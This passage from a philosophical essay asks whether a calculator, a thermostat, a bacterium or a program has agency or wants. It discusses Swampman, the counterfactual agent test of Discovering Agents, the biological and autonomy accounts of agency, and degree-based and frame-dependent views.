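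The reply and the answer both concern where purposes come from, which is different from whose they are. A woman may love music because her parents brought her up on it, but the love is still hers. So Dennett is right that the robot's history doesn't prevent its purposes from being its own. The same is true of a calculator, but this only removes one reason for denying that it has purposes. We would still need a reason to say that it has any, and in the robot's case that reason is what it does for the sake of its goals.

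### Swampman and a calculator from the same swamp

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, since he has never met anyone before, and that his words mean nothing, since he never learned them.

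Philosophers use the story as an objection to accounts like Dretske's. Swampman hasn't learned anything, so on such an account he has no reasons of his own. But he goes to the fridge just as Davidson would, with the same things happening in his brain, and it is very hard to believe that he doesn't want something to eat.

Suppose the lightning also produces a calculator, like the calculating machine in Wittgenstein's story that came into existence by accident, and it shows 5 for 2 + 2. The historical account seems right here. Nobody made this calculator for any purpose, so there is no answer it should have shown, and its stuck carry isn't a fault until somebody wants to use it for adding.

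The two cases suggest that history matters more to what a thing is for than to what it wants. Swampman's stomach may not be *for* digesting anything, if that requires ancestors whose stomachs digested food, but he could still be hungry. A defender of Dretske can point out that Swampman would start to learn immediately and would soon have reasons by any standard. That narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle whether he has a reason when he first opens the fridge.

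### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying agents by whether they would adapt if their actions had different effects, rather than by how they came about. A rock that happens to block a pipe is perfectly shaped for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

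Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. Changing either probability can reverse which way it should go:

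| Situation | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mouse reaches its chosen side with probability 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An experimenter makes one of these changes and lets the mouse learn about it, for example over many trials. If the mouse then starts going left, its choice depended on where its movements would take it and on where the cheese was. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that uses experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes they aim at. They think it improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might classify the rock as an agent.

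An ordinary calculator fails this test because it keeps sending the signal for 5 even if somebody rewires the display to show a 6 for that signal. Its designers would have changed the circuit if they had known the display would do this, so they pass the test.

*Discovering Agents* similarly argues that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it won't adapt if somebody alters its heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is close to Searle's remark that tools extend our purposes, but Kenton and colleagues add an experiment.

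An object combined with the process that created it easily qualifies as an agent, though. Even a doorstop does, because a careful carpenter would have cut it differently if doors had worked differently. In such cases the people would pass the test without the object. The informative result is that the thermostat and the calculator fail when the experimenter tests them alone.

Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as letting it find out about a change. Suppose somebody changes the rules of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses. The program that looks ahead will keep making rows until a programmer changes the rule in its memory, and will then play quite differently. The program adapts only if changing its memory counts as informing it rather than rebuilding it. This difficulty doesn't arise for an ordinary calculator, because it stores nothing about what its signals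 do.

*Discovering Agents* treats programs that learn from rewards like thermostats. The training process adapts, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its rules for acting are then frozen. Here the test can disagree with Dretske's, which depends on whether a thing has learned its reasons in the past:

| | Has it learned its reasons? | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculator | No | No |
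| Calculator with a "Right" key | Yes | Yes |
| The same calculator after somebody switches off its learning | Yes | No |
| Swampman on his first trip to the fridge | No | Yes |

On the last case, the question about adapting gives the more believable answer. If Swampman found the fridge locked, he would look for the key. The calculator that can no longer learn is harder to judge. An old dog that can no longer learn new tricks may still sit because it wants a biscuit, but we might begin to doubt this if it kept sitting for years after the biscuits stopped.

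### Whether a repair is good for the calculator

If a calculator has no wants, it may also have nothing to gain from working properly. Joel Feinberg argued in a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and future generations that interests must somehow be made up of desires, aims and similar states. A mere thing has none of these, so it has no interests and no good of its own, however valuable it is to people. A car needs petrol to run, but an empty tank is no misfortune for the car. Likewise, when we say a calculator needs a new battery, we mean that somebody needs it to have one.

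Feinberg said the same about plants, and many people find this harder to accept, because drought seems bad for a tree whether or not anybody wants the tree. One defence of the tree's interests is that natural selection gave its parts functions, and that whatever helps the parts perform those functions is good for the tree. John Basl points out that artefacts have functions too, because people select designs for what they do. If functions are enough to give a tree interests, they also give a calculator interests.

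A calculator's functions derive from human purposes, but Basl doesn't think this prevents them from giving the calculator a good of its own. Breeders also select plants for human purposes, and drought is no less bad for a tree bred for its fruit. In a 2014 paper, he accepts that machines can have interests of this kind but denies that these interests matter morally. In his view, only the interests of beings with conscious minds matter, and he didn't think the machines of the time were conscious.

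On this account, the stuck carry is bad for the calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2, and a repair would be good for it. But once the farmer chooses it for counting fence posts, it has a new function, and the same repair would harm it. A thirsty man's interest in water doesn't change when somebody else finds a new use for him. Since the calculator's supposed interest does change, it looks very much like the interest of whoever owns the calculator.

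## Where between a calculator and a person does agency begin?

A calculator's supposed interest in being repaired depends on what its owner wants from it, but a bacterium needs food regardless of what anybody wants. Without food it breaks down, and many bacteria swim towards food before that happens. Some cells seem to do more. In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, crawling after a bacterium that zigzagged among red blood cells. The neutrophil eventually caught and engulfed it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes the film in a report on biological agency and says that there is no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

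Elisabeth Pacherie's *Agency* (2026) suggests that philosophers have usually started from what people do intentionally, which makes it hard to say what simpler kinds of agency consist of. Several philosophers have therefore looked for the minimum a thing needs to act at all.

### A robot that sets cylinders upright

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit imagine a small robot with wheels, arms and camera eyes. The robot is on a table with some cylinders, and whenever one is lying on its side, the robot moves to it and stands it up. List and Pettit count the robot as a simple agent because it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match.

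List and Pettit require only that the robot be reliable under normal conditions. It may still misjudge where a cylinder is in bad light, or knock one near the edge of the table onto the floor.

A calculator arguably represents something, since the pattern 0010 in its register records that somebody pressed the 2. But it has no state that specifies how anything around it should be. For example, if the lower left bar of the display stays lit when it shouldn't, a 5 looks like a 6, and the calculator does not correct the error because no part of it detects what the display shows.

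An engineer could change that with a sensor that reads each bar, compares it with the pattern from the gates, and sends another pulse to any bar that is wrong. The calculator would then meet List and Pettit's conditions, although it could act only on its own display. Some computer memory already works similarly, checking stored digits and correcting any that have flipped, but hardly anyone would call a memory chip an agent.

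List and Pettit could accept that such a chip is a very small agent, or they could require more varied behavior. The robot has to find its way to a cylinder anywhere on the table, whereas the sensor always sends the same pulse. But variety comes in degrees, and their conditions set no minimum.

### Guiding a movement

Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens, whatever caused it beforehand. She may guide it without intervening, like a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with her speed and direction but ready to brake or steer.

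Frankfurt contrasts this with the way a person's pupils widen as the light fades. The widening is useful, but a mechanism in her eyes controls it, not the person herself. Simple animals can guide their movements too. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy ties strings to them and pulls.

An ordinary calculator guides nothing, because it doesn't monitor what happens after its gates set the display. A thermostat does make corrections, such as keeping the heating on for longer when somebody opens a window. But it is unclear whether the thermostat guides the heating or a mechanism inside it does, as a mechanism in the eye controls a person's pupils. We can make this distinction for a person because there is so much more to her than the mechanism in her eyes. A thermostat is hardly more than its mechanism, so one could say either that the thermostat itself does the guiding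 or that there is nothing there to do it. Frankfurt's distinction therefore works best when we already know that we are dealing with an agent.

In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), Tyler Burge attributes agency to organisms as simple as the paramecium, a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Burge counts this swimming as primitive agency because it is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism and serves the organism's needs. Digestion also serves those needs, but it is a process within the organism, not something the whole organism does. Burge thinks a paramecium can act without perceiving or representing anything, so he requires less for agency than List and Pettit do.

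The neutrophil is a difficult case for Burge because it is a whole cell but also part of a person. When it catches a bacterium, the person hasn't chased anything and probably doesn't know it happened. If the neutrophil acts, something inside an agent can act without the agent acting.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality), it must be an active source of what passes between them (interactional asymmetry), and it must regulate this by norms of its own (normativity). They illustrate the conditions with cases that fail:

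- A gas in a container has no individuality, because only the container keeps it together.
- A kitten whose mother is warming it gets what it needs, but the mother is the active one.
- A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but the tremors don't answer to any norm of hers.

A bacterium that swims towards nutrients meets all three conditions.

Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. Supplying the energy for a movement can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can we just measure whether the system or its surroundings have more influence on the movement. Somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it are both at the mercy of gravity and the air almost all the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues write the difference like this:

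dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two lines, S and E each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, the system's own state changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q, for some period T. The diver replaces standing on rock with falling freely by bending her knees and pushing off. The person who slips falls the same way but didn't bring about that change.

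A calculator that switches itself off after a few minutes seems to do something similar, since it stops responding to most of its keys and saves its battery. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to be a network of processes in which each depends on another, helps to keep another going, and would run down without the others. A cell meets this requirement because its reactions build the membrane that holds them together. A calculator fails it because its gates don't make or repair one another, and a gate still works after somebody removes it.

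Barandiaran and colleagues think norms also come from the network. Some changes would make a bacterium fall apart, so it has to do certain things to continue existing. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) says that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. A cup of tea cools to room temperature and stays there. A bacterium that reached equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead, whereas a calculator can lie in a drawer for a year and still add as well as before.

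This account explains why a norm can belong to a system without anyone having chosen it. It is less clear that every agent must sustain itself. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed may depend entirely on machines and nurses, but she still acts when she asks somebody to open the window. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the self-sustaining processes needn't be metabolic. They also count patterns of brain activity and social habits, and they say being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. But the more kinds of process they allow, the harder it is to deny agency to a machine whose habits sustain one another.

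### Whether anything determined can act

Helen Steward would exclude the calculator for a different reason. She holds that agency is incompatible with determinism, as *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Most philosophers who say this mean human agency, but Steward thinks that most animals, if not all, are agents, and that even the simplest of them couldn't exist in a fully determined world.

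Steward argues that acting means settling something. When a dog runs round a tree to the left, it settles which way it will go. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled this, leaving the dog nothing to settle. Since dogs plainly do act, she concludes that the world can't be deterministic. If Steward is right, no deterministic device is an agent, however complicated it is.

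A compatibilist can answer with the example of a postman who never fails. It may be certain on Monday that a letter will arrive on Tuesday, but he is still the one who delivers it, and he does so on Tuesday. In the same way, the past may guarantee that the dog will go left, but only because the dog will see a squirrel there and want to catch it.

Steward could reply that the postman delivers the letter without settling whether it arrives. That is true if a matter can be settled only while it is still open, but the compatibilist denies that acting requires settling in this sense. We can test this by imagining two worlds in which dogs make exactly the same movements for the same reasons. In one of them, small chance events in the dogs' brains could have turned out differently, though they never did. On Steward's view, dogs fetch sticks in that world, but nothing in the other world has ever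 acted.

That is hard to believe, and so is the idea that we can find out whether physics is deterministic by watching dogs. Steward's argument is still worth taking seriously, because it does feel as though our actions are up to us only if they aren't already fixed.

Whether a calculator is an agent doesn't depend on who is right about determinism. A calculator that added a random digit to its answers wouldn't be deterministic, but it still wouldn't be an agent.

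### Six cases

The following table applies these criteria to six cases, most of which their authors didn't discuss. It assumes that all four devices are deterministic.

| | List and Pettit | Frankfurt | Burge | Barandiaran and colleagues | Steward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Cylinder robot | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
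| Bacterium | Disputed | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Disputed |
| Chess program | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Burge's column has "No" for all the devices because his account is about organisms. Anyone who tried to extend it to machines that behave as a coordinated whole would have to explain what a machine needs.

Whether the thermostat is an agent on List and Pettit's criteria is disputed, because its reading looks like a very simple representation and its setting looks like a very simple goal. Whether they count as such depends on how much variety an agent needs, as with the sensor in the display. The chess program represents the board, and Crook points out in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that such programs also represent how good each position is. But the program can act only on the game, so it is an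 agent by List and Pettit's standard if a game counts as an environment. Frankfurt's standard is harder to apply to it, because he was writing about bodily movements and the program has no body.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a largely random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on the whole it moves towards the food. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the bacterium detects only changes in concentration, not its own movement through space. So even if it represents something, it doesn't represent where the food is. It is also unclear whether the bacterium itself guides its swimming, in Frankfurt's sense, or whether a mechanism inside it does. Steward's claim is about animals, so it doesn't cover bacteria. The tumbling may involve real chance, but chance alone isn't enough for the bacterium to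 settle anything.

The accounts put the robot and the bacterium in opposite orders. List and Pettit's criteria clearly include the robot, while those of Barandiaran and colleagues clearly include the bacterium. So we can't arrange the six cases in a single line and ask where on it agency begins. The accounts do agree about the calculator and the person.

### From a calculator to a piece of cardboard

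In his comments on Hauser's paper, Rapaport goes in the other direction and asks how simple a device can be and still think. Hauser and Rapaport print his series, which starts with the calculator Cal:

1. Cal Jr. can add but can't subtract, multiply or divide.
2. MiniCal can only add 2 and 3.
3. MicroCal, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other.
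4. NanoCal is a piece of paper that says "2 + 3 = 5".

Rapaport then asks about a book of mathematical tables, the printed text of Cal's program, and an encyclopedia. He thinks anyone who accepts Hauser's argument should say that even MiniCal thinks. Beyond MiniCal, he is tempted to say that we have crossed a boundary, but he isn't sure where it is. His best guess is that it lies between physical devices that run programs and things that just sit there, like texts.

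This is a sensible place to look, since whoever turns over the cardboard does all the work. But MiniCal may be on the same side as the cardboard. If it is a button wired to a lamp shaped like a 5, it works like a doorbell, and by Dietrich's standard it doesn't add, because its procedure wouldn't work for any other sum.

Rapaport was asking about thinking, but we can construct a similar series for agency. The first case is the robot that finds and raises any fallen cylinder. In the second, the robot is bolted to the table and can raise only the cylinder in front of it. In the third, a switch and a lever attached to the cylinder replace the robot and push the cylinder up whenever it tips. In the fourth, a weight in the cylinder's base replaces the switch and lever, so the cylinder rocks back by itself. In the fifth, the cylinder is glued to the table.

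The cylinder ends up standing in every case. The robot detects the fall and corrects it, whereas nothing in the weighted cylinder registers a fall. The switch and lever are an intermediate case, because it is hard to say whether closing a switch amounts to representing that the cylinder has tipped.

### Vague boundaries

Some steps in series like these must matter, even if we can't say which, so there can be a real difference between the two ends even though the series may suggest otherwise. If no step mattered, we could conclude that the weighted cylinder is an agent because the robot is. We could also conclude that the robot is not an agent because the glued cylinder isn't one, and these conclusions contradict each other.

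Day turns into night with no first second of night. Some moments at dusk are neither clearly day nor clearly night, but noon is still clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Rapaport makes a similar comparison with life. People and amoebae are alive, but it is hard to say whether viruses are. This uncertainty about viruses gives us no reason to doubt that a person is alive and a stone is not.

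A dog finds its way home, recognises its owner and learns from its mistakes, and an oyster does little or none of this. These are reasons to credit the dog with thought and not the oyster, even if we wouldn't know what to say about some of the animals in between. Philosophers have sometimes reasoned as though, without a clear boundary, they had to include every case or none. Hauser quotes a letter in which Descartes argues that there is no reason to credit some animals with thought unless we credit all of them. Descartes finds oysters and sponges too imperfect for us to believe that they think, so he concludes that no animals do.

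### More or less of an agent

Whether something comes in degrees is a separate question from whether its boundary is vague, and neither implies the other. Age comes in degrees, but in many countries a person becomes a legal adult on a particular birthday. Rapaport's view that thinking comes in degrees is therefore a different claim from saying that its boundary is vague, and we can ask whether agency comes in degrees too.

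Crook proposes that agency varies along eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (reflecting on one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning, and temporal coherence (coordinating earlier actions with later ones). He compares a bacterium, a human, an industrial robot and an AI system by plotting a profile of each, using values he says are only estimates.

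An ordinary calculator might score well on structural coherence, since its parts work together closely, but would score very low on almost everything else. It starts nothing by itself, doesn't learn, and doesn't coordinate one sum with the next. A person does at least as well on every dimension and far better on most, so it makes sense to call her much more of an agent. The chess program and the bacterium are harder to rank. The program coordinates its moves over a long game but has no body to maintain, while the bacterium maintains its body but plans nothing. Unless somebody can say how to weigh planning against embodiment, neither is simply more of an agent than the other.

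Wanting may begin at a different point from agency. If Burge is right that a paramecium acts without representing anything, and if wanting something requires representing it, then a paramecium acts without wanting anything.

### Made only of arithmetic

People sometimes argue that no program can want anything, because even the most complicated program is only a great deal of arithmetic:

1. Every step of the program is a simple operation on numbers.
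2. No simple operation on numbers wants anything.
3. So the program doesn't want anything.

Both premises are plausible. Rapaport mentions a theorem that any computation can be built from basic operations by doing them in sequence, selecting between them, and repeating them. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Inferring that a whole lacks a property just because each of its parts lacks it is the fallacy of composition, since a house, for example, has a roof even though none of its bricks does.

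At least in people, wanting seems to depend on how the parts work together. No nerve cell in a thirsty man wants water, although he does, and he couldn't want it if his cells were separated and kept alive in different dishes. Some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. If every part of a fence is wooden, the fence is wooden, however the parts are arranged. The argument about programs would work if wanting were like being wooden.

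A critic can repair the argument by adding the premise that no arrangement of arithmetic could produce a want. Anyone who thinks that wants require experience, and that computation can never produce experience, would accept this premise. The argument is then no longer fallacious, but its conclusion depends entirely on the new premise, which needs its own defence.

Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that any program wants anything either. Rapaport speculates that if thinking is just a kind of computing that arithmetic can express, Cal could do all of it, even understand language, through a very long series of sums. Suppose somebody used Cal in this way to play chess. She would follow a long list of instructions, enter each sum, and use the result to find the next instruction. Cal would do all the arithmetic, but this is the same kind of work it does for a grocery bill. The instructions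 and the person following them would provide the order of the sums, the branches and the repetitions, so if anything in this arrangement wanted to win, it wouldn't be Cal.

### Programs that learn and programs that talk

Recent work on artificial agency mostly concerns programs that learn. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), Patrick Butlin argued that programs that learn from rewards can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons, in a fairly modest sense. The calculator with a "Right" key learns from rewards, but it would be a marginal case at best, because its answers don't affect which sum someone enters next.

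Leonard Dung's "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024) compares systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. Unlike Crook's list, Dung's leaves out embodiment, on which AI systems tend to do badly. A program may therefore look more like an agent on Dung's list than on Crook's, even if Dung and Crook agree about what it does.

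Crook's main example is a program that recommends videos and learns to keep people watching. He rates it high on goal-directedness and structural coherence, fairly high on learning and flexibility, and very low on reflexivity and embodiment. Its autonomy is also limited because, like a calculator, it does nothing until a user prompts it. But it differs from a calculator because it chooses what to show next partly to influence what the user does later.

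Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, distinguishes accounts of agency that look for a pattern in an AI system's behaviour, often inspired by Dennett, from accounts that require real internal representations. He thinks the second kind should also require some unity of purpose. This requirement is difficult to apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because the same model may help one person argue for a new road and another argue against it. The model as a whole seems to have no single purpose concerning the road, though it may pursue one quite consistently within a conversation.

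### Choosing a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They adapt four properties from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They claim that whether a system has each property depends on a choice they call arbitrary, and that these choices together make up a frame of reference.

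Whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where we draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, an accountant with her calculator is certainly an agent, while the calculator alone is not. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and his colleagues acknowledged about their own method.

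Goals are difficult to use as a test of agency because some goal will fit any behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. For example, a goal that rates every outcome equally fits anything a system could do. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need a further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and they mention Dennett's appeal to usefulness as one candidate. Adaptation raises a similar problem, because a calculator adapts whenever somebody presses a different key if any change in output counts, but never adapts if only a change in its rule does.

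Barandiaran and colleagues reject this view, at least for boundaries. They argue that if a system needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This isn't a strong objection to Abel and colleagues, because a frame needn't depend on anyone using it. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the ground, even if nobody is watching.

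The comparison with motion works less well for goals and adaptation. Two people who disagree about whether a calculator adapts can agree that its output changes and its rule doesn't. They are using "adapt" in two senses, and once each explains which she means, they have nothing left to settle by choosing a frame. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't given a formal proof, but they expect their conclusion to hold however people end up defining agency. However, some of the choices in their frames look like parts of the definition, so a precise definition would already include them.

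Even if agency is relative to a frame, some frames are more useful than others. To count the calculator as an agent, we would have to treat any change in output as adaptation and accept "show whatever the circuits produce" as a goal. In that frame, a faulty calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 would achieve its goal as well as one that shows 4.
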